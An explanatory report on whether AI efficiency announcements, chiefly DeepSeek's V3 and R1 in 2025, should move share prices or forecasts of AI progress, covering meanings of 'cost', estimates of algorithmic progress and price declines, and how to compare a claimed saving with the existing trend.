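# Should a sudden AI efficiency breakthrough move markets or forecasts of AI progress?

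## What does an AI efficiency announcement claim?

In an AI efficiency announcement, a developer says that a new model or method does the same work as earlier ones at lower cost. Such news can move share prices. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 16.9 per cent on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a model that could compete with American ones at potentially a fraction of the cost (Choe, 2025, *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*).

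"Cost" in a headline about AI efficiency can mean at least six things, and a large reduction in one may leave the others unchanged.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts the next token well. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests.

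Researchers measure the computation used in training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built its January 2025 release, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). The rule of thumb therefore puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion).

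Developers pay for chips by time. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. The main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training used 2,048 GPUs for about 54 days, or about 2.66 million GPU-hours.

DeepSeek also published the model's parameters, or weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Outsiders can therefore check part of an efficiency claim by counting the parameters and measuring what the model costs to run, but they cannot count the tokens used in training. The chief executive of the American developer Anthropic pointed out this gap two days after the market fall (Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*).

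### Six meanings of "cost"

| Measure | Usual unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | All the arithmetic that goes into training one model |
| Cost of the final training run | GPU-hours or dollars | Chip time for the run that produced the released version |
| Developer's total spending | Dollars per year | Research, trial runs, staff, data and inference, as well as final runs |
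| Cost of inference | Dollars per token or per answer | Chip time for answering requests |
| Price | Dollars per million tokens | What the customer pays |
| Memory use | Bytes | Chip memory that holds the parameters and the text in progress |

Dividing the FLOP in a training run by the number a chip performs in an hour gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rent gives the cost in dollars. A developer can therefore cut the cost without reducing the FLOP, either by using fewer GPU-hours or by paying less rent. DeepSeek's engineers reduced GPU-hours by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips handle faster, and by keeping the chips calculating while data travelled between them. A run that cost a tenth of the usual price may have needed a tenth of the usual FLOP, or it may have needed just as many but used chips that were cheaper to rent and did more work per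 hour.

The final training run is only part of the work of making a model. The research group Epoch AI broke down the 2024 spending of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, separating the runs that produced released models from the experimental runs that prepared for them. Epoch AI later added two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to the comparison. Final runs took less than half of the computing budget for research and development at all three companies.

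DeepSeek's much-quoted $5.576 million covers the final training run but not the earlier research, and assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. On the day of the market fall, McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put it at 3 to 5 per cent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop its o1 model. McKenna does not specify what OpenAI's figure covers, so a reader cannot tell whether the two sums are for the same kind of work. Comparing DeepSeek's figure with a company's total expenses would be a worse mismatch. Epoch AI estimates, partly from press reports, that Anthropic's 2025 expenses came to $9.7 billion. DeepSeek's run looks some 1,700 times cheaper than that, but the ratio would be almost as large if the two companies trained their models in exactly the same way.

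Company spending has grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

Inference is a separate cost from R&D. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If usage stayed the same, a method that halved the cost of inference would cut the total by less than a sixth.

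The price of using a model includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of running it. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic's gross margin was 40 per cent, so about 60 cents of each dollar of sales went to inference. A developer can cut its price without any technical advance, by accepting a thinner margin or by selling at a loss to win customers. The price per token also doesn't show how many tokens an answer needs, and some models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. If the price per token halves but the model writes four times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much.

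### Memory and the KV cache

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The KV cache stores information about the earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them each time. It works like a set of index cards, one for each word of a long letter, that saves a translator from rereading the whole letter before writing each new word. Each card has a heading for finding it again, called the key (K), and notes on what the word contributes, called the value (V). The cache grows with the text, and every customer's conversation needs its own.

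In a hypothetical example, a model stores 100 kilobytes of data for each token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes. A chip with 40 gigabytes of free memory can hold four such conversations. A method that shrinks the stored data to a quarter of its size lets the chip hold sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 uses a method of this kind, storing a compressed version of each token's data from which it can reconstruct the full version.

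Running more conversations on each chip can make inference cheaper. But a fourfold cut in the cache would cut the cost of AI by much less than fourfold, because the parameters need memory too (671 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3, at one byte each), and a smaller cache does not by itself reduce the arithmetic needed for training.

### Algorithmic progress and the compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress means needing less compute over time to reach a given level of performance because of better methods and data, rather than better chips. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

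Researchers measure the improvement from a single method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score on a test and a new method needs 10²⁴, the gain is 3. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. If the gain holds at the larger scale, a developer who uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method gets a result that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ with the old one.

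Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They start by comparing methods at equal compute. They take a model trained with compute C, measure how much better it scores with the new technique, and estimate the compute C′ that the old approach would need to match that score. The gain is C′/C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead compare methods at equal performance and let the gain vary with scale. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that scale.

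An efficiency gain can vary greatly with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Those experiments used very small models, but they are a reason to ask at what scale a developer measured its gain.

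The choice of test matters as much. One technique that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, training a model on human examples and preferences, was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute at following instructions, but it gave no gain on many standard language tests. A technique that is worth extra training compute may also need more compute for inference. Another technique, in which a second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best, was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on a mathematics test, but inference took about 200 times as much compute.

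### On trend, level shift or slope change

AI costs were already falling before any given announcement, so the size of a saving means little unless it is compared with what the existing trend would have delivered by the same date.

An announced efficiency gain may be a point on the existing trend, at about the cost an informed observer expected. It can still be ingenious, since the trend in algorithmic progress is made up of discoveries. It may instead be a level shift, a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old rate. Or it may be part of a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself.

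The table below shows the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The compute starts at 100 and follows an invented trend, falling by a factor of three each year. The level shift is a further one-time fall by a factor of three in year 1. With the slope change, compute falls by a factor of nine each year after year 1, instead of three.

| Year | Trend continues | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
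| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

With the level shift, a developer announces a ninefold saving in year 1. The trend already predicted a threefold saving, so the trend residual, the part of the saving that is news, is nine divided by three, or 3. After that, costs stay exactly one year ahead of the trend. The slope change has no visible effect in year 1, but by year 4 it has cut costs to one twenty-seventh of the trend level. The two columns agree in year 2, so an observer with only that year's figure could not tell them apart.

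"Slope" here means how fast the field advances from year to year. The slopes discussed in the Epoch AI essay and by Gundlach and colleagues instead describe how performance improves as compute grows. A method can steepen that kind of slope without lastingly changing the field's pace.

Commentators who call an announcement an "inflection point" usually mean a slope change. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve switches from bending one way to bending the other. On an S-shaped growth curve, growth is fastest at that point and slows afterward, which is nearly the opposite of what the commentators mean.

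### Two decisions

An AI efficiency announcement affects investors' and forecasters' decisions in different ways. Investors have to decide whether shares are worth more or less than their current price, while forecasters have to decide whether AI will reach some level of ability sooner or later than they had thought.

A gain that beats the trend should fairly clearly make forecast dates earlier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a level shift of 3 means that a fixed amount of physical compute is enough for that ability about a year sooner. This assumes the gain holds at the scale of frontier models, those among the most capable when released. A slope change brings distant dates forward by much more than near ones. An on-trend point gives a forecaster who had the trend right no reason to change the forecast.

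An investor cannot be sure whether a method that needs fewer chips per model will lower or raise chip sales. Developers may buy fewer chips, or the method may make so many new uses worthwhile that they buy more. Share prices also already reflect expectations about future costs, so only a departure from those expectations is news. It also matters who made the advance, because a new rival can reduce the profits of established developers even when the technical trend has not changed. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that DeepSeek-V3 was at best on trend, and that what was new was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

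So an efficiency gain can affect markets without changing forecasts of AI progress, or the reverse. A much smaller KV cache might matter a good deal to a memory-chip maker but hardly at all to a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If a developer uses a threefold gain in training efficiency to build a stronger model for the same money, the forecast changes but the developer's chip order stays the same.

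## How fast was AI already getting cheaper?

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability and the price of running a model at a given level of performance had both been falling for years before DeepSeek's announcement. They fall at different speeds and for partly different reasons, so a claimed saving in training should be compared with the trend in training compute, and a price cut with the trend in prices.

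### Training compute and the problem of attribution

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance had fallen roughly threefold a year. They estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which averages closer to 2.5-fold a year.

Developers used more compute and better methods nearly every year, so it is hard to estimate how much each contributed to the improvement. A strong effect of compute with slow algorithmic progress may fit the data about as well as a weak effect of compute with fast algorithmic progress.

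Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, also make long trends hard to measure. Models now reach top scores on most new benchmarks within a year or two, so a single benchmark rarely stays useful for long enough.

### The Rosetta Stone method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to get round both problems. It begins by placing all models on one scale. A benchmark can't separate two models if it is much too easy or much too hard for both, but if enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, researchers can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The paper assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50 per cent when the two are equal, and it follows an S-shaped curve toward 100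 as capability rises above difficulty and toward 0 as it falls below.

They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with zero set at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models available at any given time improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The next step relates a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

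C = k log F + b

Because of the logarithm, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability, and k sets how large that amount is. The number b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If two developers use equal compute, the one with the higher b gets the more capable model.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models that differed in compute but not in methods. They used Meta's Llama models, which come in families of several sizes that share one training recipe. Within a family b stays the same, so k is the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute. Three families had enough data, with four models in each, and their slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. At that average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

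Given k, b for any other model is C − k log F. Among the models that led in capability when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. If a developer uses that improvement to save compute while keeping capability the same, k log F can fall by 0.297 a year. Since k is 0.168, log F can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. These are natural logarithms, so compute falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6. The central estimate is therefore that reaching the same capability takes about a sixth as much training compute as a year earlier.

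Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained partly on the outputs of a larger model. A distilled model seems to need very little training compute for its ability, because the count omits the compute used to train the larger model.

### How firm is the sixfold figure?

The central estimate is sixfold a year, but the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Most of that width comes from k. The rate is about fivefold a year with the value from the first Llama family, fourfold with Llama 2, and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value, but they had no strong reason to drop it. The central estimate therefore rests on the slopes of twelve models from a single developer.

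They also had too little data to test whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so they had to assume it does. If the savings from other methods grow with scale, as the Transformer's did, compute requirements may be falling faster for models at 10²⁵ FLOP than for models at 10²¹.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The most capable model at a given time may not be the most efficient, since a developer can take the lead with ordinary methods and a lot of compute. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which they call the frontier of algorithmic quality, the central estimate rose to about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to 40-fold.

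The same distinction may explain the much higher figure in a December 2025 forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A critic attributed the result mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with far less. The critic expected that excluding them would give roughly the same answer as earlier work. For the same reason, a developer who compares a new model with a compute-heavy one makes the efficiency gain look larger. If the older model was among the most efficient of its time, ninefold a year is the better rate to compare against.

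### A developer's own account

Outsiders often have to guess how much compute went into a model, and errors in those guesses carry over into their estimates of algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a later clarification established that the 10²⁶ figure includes training after the initial learning from text.

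If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they underestimate the quality of its methods. With k at 0.168, an outsider who triples the true figure puts b too low by about 0.18, which is more than seven months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would leave the estimated yearly rate unchanged. But if outsiders overestimate compute by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, the true rate is higher than the estimate. Kaplan's remarks about compute concern models newer than those in the Rosetta Stone data, so they are mainly a reason for caution when using public estimates to extend that trend through 2026.

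Kaplan's statement is good evidence that methods have mattered more than compute at one company, but it is compatible with almost any yearly rate in the range from Ho and colleagues. The word "dominated" doesn't specify a share. In the Rosetta Stone figures, better methods would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year with compute held constant, a little over half of the 0.55 that the best models gained. *My picture of the present in AI*, a commentator's essay, guesses perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. Such shares don't settle the yearly rate, because it also depends on how fast compute grew. If a developer doubles its training compute each year and measures progress by the logarithm of effective compute, methods that account for 60 per cent of that progress multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, and methods that account for 80 per cent multiply it by 16.

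### The price of running a model

Better methods, better chips and smaller profit margins can all lower the price of an answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the total fall in price and then divided it among these causes.

The study used token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, and took the lowest price offered for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks). Multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of running each full benchmark, including long chains of reasoning.

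Gundlach and colleagues then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of this cost depends on the model's score and the date. The date term shows how fast the price falls for a fixed score. For their main results, they excluded any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, reasoning that a buyer who cares about value would never choose it. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for science, 11.7 for mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering. The software engineering estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 32 does not rule out a price increase.

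To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can sell access to such a model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of the computing, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect technical improvement. The difference between how fast prices fell for open-weight models and for the market as a whole gives a rough measure of shrinking margins. For hardware, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance drops by 30 per cent a year, a factor of about 1.4. They attributed the rest to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation.

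The table applies this division to their published rates. The three causes in each column multiply to give the total.

| Yearly factor | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The price for mathematics fell more than twice as fast as the price for science, yet the estimated contribution of algorithms is almost the same for both, about threefold a year. This agreement gives the method some support. But the algorithmic figure is what remains after accounting for the other two causes, so it includes any error in estimating them. If the companies that host open-weight models also cut their margins during these months, the calculation attributes that cut to better algorithms. The estimates also depend on using only the best-value open-weight models.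 Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced.

The best available performance, however, became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models that reason at greater length. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. A customer who always wants the best model can therefore pay more each year even as last year's performance gets cheaper.

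### Fiftyfold, thirteenfold or twofold?

Other researchers have reported very different rates of price decline. In 2025, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reported that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers set a series of minimum scores, found the cheapest model that met each one over time, and fitted a trend to the price per token. In March 2023, for example, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 per cent and cost $0.12 per million tokens.

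Epoch AI's newest study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives a much lower average. It measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

The example that accompanied this study shows a much steeper cost decline than the study's average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold, which over 18 months is about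 80-fold a year. Anyone who took that pair of models as the trend would expect far too much of the next release.

At the other extreme, Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied token prices within tiers of the market. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. These are 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold declines per year. But models within a tier also improve. Today's economy model can do much more than its predecessor of three years ago, and the price per token doesn't reflect that improvement.

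| Study | What stays fixed | What the buyer pays for | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A minimum benchmark score | One token | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score | A full run of the benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | A benchmark score | Reaching that score | 13-fold |
| Du | A tier of the market | One token | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

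### Why the price estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons why their result is so far below the median in Epoch AI's 2025 study. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the price of a token, they started in April 2024 and so missed any unusually rapid price falls before then, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Epoch AI's own checks weaken the first two explanations. When its researchers compared token prices with the full cost of an evaluation, the rates of decline differed by at most a factor of two (400-fold versus 200-fold a year). However, they had excluded reasoning models, whose long answers are the main reason to count tokens. Epoch AI also found that prices fell faster in the later period. Removing data from before January 2024 raised the median decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so a later start should have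 raised the estimate in *The Price of Progress* rather than lowered it.

The larger number of models and the way each team grouped them probably matter more. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend for each minimum score, sometimes to as few as four models, and each of those scores had been a record when a model first reached it. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one trend across high and low scores. When they split the science results into bands, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The price of recently achieved performance falls very quickly, while the price of older, simpler performance is already low and falls slowly. A study based mainly on new records will therefore show a much faster fall than one that averages over all levels.

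The benchmark can also mislead because developers sometimes train on material close to the test questions, by accident or design. Epoch AI notes that using knowledge of a benchmark in training seems to have become more common since 2024. This reduces the cost of reaching a given score more than it reduces the cost of useful work.

Distillation also makes prices fall faster than the compute needed for training. Once a large model exists, a developer can train a small one on its outputs and sell most of the same ability at a fraction of the price. Customers benefit immediately, and the full gain shows up in price studies. But someone had to train the large model first, and the next advance at the frontier may cost as much as before. So a tenfold fall in the price of last year's performance is not evidence that the compute needed for new capabilities has fallen tenfold.

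Price estimates that count the whole cost of reaching a fixed score deserve the most weight, because they come closest to measuring what a customer buys. In these estimates, the cost fell 5- to 13-fold a year. Rates of 50-fold and above apply to performance that was recently at the frontier.

### What saving does the trend predict?

If costs fall by a factor of r each year, the expected saving after m months is a factor of r^(m/12). For example, if costs fall sixfold a year, the expected saving after six months is a factor of the square root of 6, or about 2.4. The table uses the older threefold estimate of algorithmic progress and the two central figures from Ho and colleagues.

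| Rate of progress | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 6-fold a year | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 9-fold a year | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9 |

Suppose a developer announces a model that matches a rival's with a fifth of the training compute, and the rival trained its model six months earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the trend predicts a 2.4-fold saving over those six months. The trend residual is then 5 ÷ 2.4, or about 2, which puts the developer about five months ahead of the trend. At threefold a year the residual is 2.9, and at ninefold it is 1.7. Across the full range of annual rates, from 1 to 50, the predicted six-month saving runs from nothing to sevenfold, so even a fivefold gain might be no better than the trend. Progress is also uneven, so a single release can land above or below the average rate even when that rate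 hasn't changed.

The months should be counted from the training of the older model to the training of the newer one, but developers rarely publish those dates, so release dates are the usual substitute. The choice of older model has a large effect on the advertised saving. At sixfold a year, the expected saving over a model that is 18 months old is nearly 15-fold, so a developer could truthfully advertise "15 times less compute" for a result that exactly matched the trend.

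The same formula works for prices if you replace the training rate with a price trend. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the price of a given score should fall 1.9-fold in three months and 3.6-fold in six. A company that offers the performance of six months ago at a quarter of the price has made a 4-fold cut, about a tenth more than the trend predicts.

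## Was DeepSeek's cheap model of 2025 ahead of the trend?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. Whether V3 looks ahead of the trend depends on how efficient the older model it is compared with was. V3 looks far ahead compared with Meta's largest Llama model, but roughly on trend compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

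### What the $5.6 million paid for

The table combines the costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* with the costs DeepSeek published for R1 eight months later, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Both sets of costs are based on a rent of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market.

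| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training on examples and feedback | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
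| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The R1 figure made its own headlines in September 2025, but it covers only the added reasoning training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The two total about $5.9 million when the base model's cost is not rounded up.

The V3 total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and probably also the cost of training an internal R1 model, which wrote worked solutions for V3's last training stage. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for that stage would hardly have been enough to train the R1 model too. When DeepSeek trained an older model on such solutions, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 74.6 to 83.2. V3 may also have learned from OpenAI's models for free, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers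 written by them, though it says it did not add such text on purpose.

DeepSeek's hardware cost far more than V3's final run. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies also use them for trading, research and serving customers. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of the estimated fleet. Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, but he took the chip count from SemiAnalysis, so his figure is not a second estimate of the fleet's size.

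Outside estimates of V3's actual cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Much of that range comes from differences in what the estimates include. The $5.576 million figure, if accurate, is the right one to compare with the cost of another model's final training run.

### Checking the claim from outside

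Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of training. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* tested this by estimating how much of the chips' maximum output the training used. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 2.66 million GPU-hours could supply at most 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 23 per cent of that maximum. If DeepSeek had reported only a fraction of its real GPU-hours, the percentage would probably have been implausibly high. Epoch AI found 23 per cent unimpressive, and thought the harder question was why the run had cost so much. The check assumes that DeepSeek accurately reported using 14.8 trillion training tokens, a number in line with other models of similar scale.

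Epoch AI also estimated the cost of R1's reasoning training before DeepSeek published it. The estimate, about $1 million, was more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. Patel and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal how many chips the company had. If DeepSeek's figures are right, the main runs used 512 chips for less than two weeks. Those figures leave out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on other chips.

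### What made V3 cheap

Most of the saving in arithmetic came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every parameter helps to process every token. V3 divides most of its parameters into small sub-networks called experts. In each layer with experts, a router picks 8 of 256 for each token, and one more expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic per token.

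Routers tend to overload a few experts, so the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert an adjustable score that affects only which experts the router chooses. After each training step, the score falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the result on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3 but slightly lowered the result on a general-knowledge test.

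Mixture of experts can also slow training, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to them and back. Epoch AI calculated that just sending the data out could have taken 11 days over the cluster's slower network, and that all the transfers together could easily have taken longer than the 55-day run. The H800 added to the problem because it computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches through the chips from both ends so that data for one batch travels while the chips compute on another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

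Training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones can in theory double the speed of the main calculations, but it increases rounding errors. When many values share one scale, a single very large value can make that scale too coarse for the others. DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale, added up results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model out of the 8-bit format. In two trials of about a trillion tokens each, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

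DeepSeek compresses the KV cache with a method it calls multi-head latent attention. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in memory at about 93 per cent, but the model does more arithmetic on long texts. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead instead of one, which improved its scores on most benchmarks and can speed up its answers.

| Method | Main saving | Before V3 | New in V3 |
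|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | FLOP | Google's GShard (2020), Mixtral (January 2024), DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Balancing without the usual penalty |
| Latent attention | Memory during inference | DeepSeek-V2 | Little |
| 8-bit training | GPU-hours | Smaller published trials | A published success at very large scale |
| Communication scheduling | GPU-hours | Simpler schedules | DualPipe |
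| Two-token prediction | Better results from the same text | A 2024 research paper | A modified version at larger scale |

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture, at least, was not a sudden surprise, though it acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. Accounts of 8-bit training differ more. Patel and colleagues say leading American developers had been using it for some time, whereas Lockwood, in *DeepSeek R1*, describes V3 as one of the first frontier models known to have used it. Both could be right, because closed developers publish little about their methods.

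A comparison in FLOP misses the savings from 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling, while a comparison in dollars includes them.

### Compared with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about five months before DeepSeek released V3. Epoch AI reports that V3 matched or beat Llama with about a tenth of the compute. Most of the gap in compute comes from Llama's dense design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses.

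If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the trend predicts the following saving over five months:

6^(5/12) ≈ 2.1

The trend residual is therefore 10 ÷ 2.1, or about 4.7, which is a lead of about ten months at the same rate. The choice of rate matters less here than one might expect.

| Assumed rate | Predicted saving in 5 months | Trend residual |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.6 | 6.3 |
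| 6-fold a year | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 9-fold a year | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 50-fold a year | 5.1 | 2.0 |

V3 is twice as efficient as predicted, even at the top of the range from Ho and colleagues. It would be exactly on trend only if compute requirements fell about 250-fold a year.

The tenfold figure probably understates the saving, because V3 was the better model and matching Llama exactly would have taken less compute than V3 used. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base version scored 61.6 on a mathematics benchmark and Llama's scored 49.0, although the two were nearly level on several tests of common sense and factual recall. However, the gap between release dates may understate the time between the two models, because DeepSeek released V3 almost as soon as it had finished training and Meta may have taken longer. If Meta finished three months before release, the gap is eight months, the predicted saving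 is 3.3-fold and the residual falls to 3.0.

### Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and declined to be more exact. He guessed that better hardware and methods together were cutting the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be the weaker model, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two factors, he argued that it would be entirely normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train as the American models of a year earlier. The real difference was no larger than that, so V3 was on trend at best.

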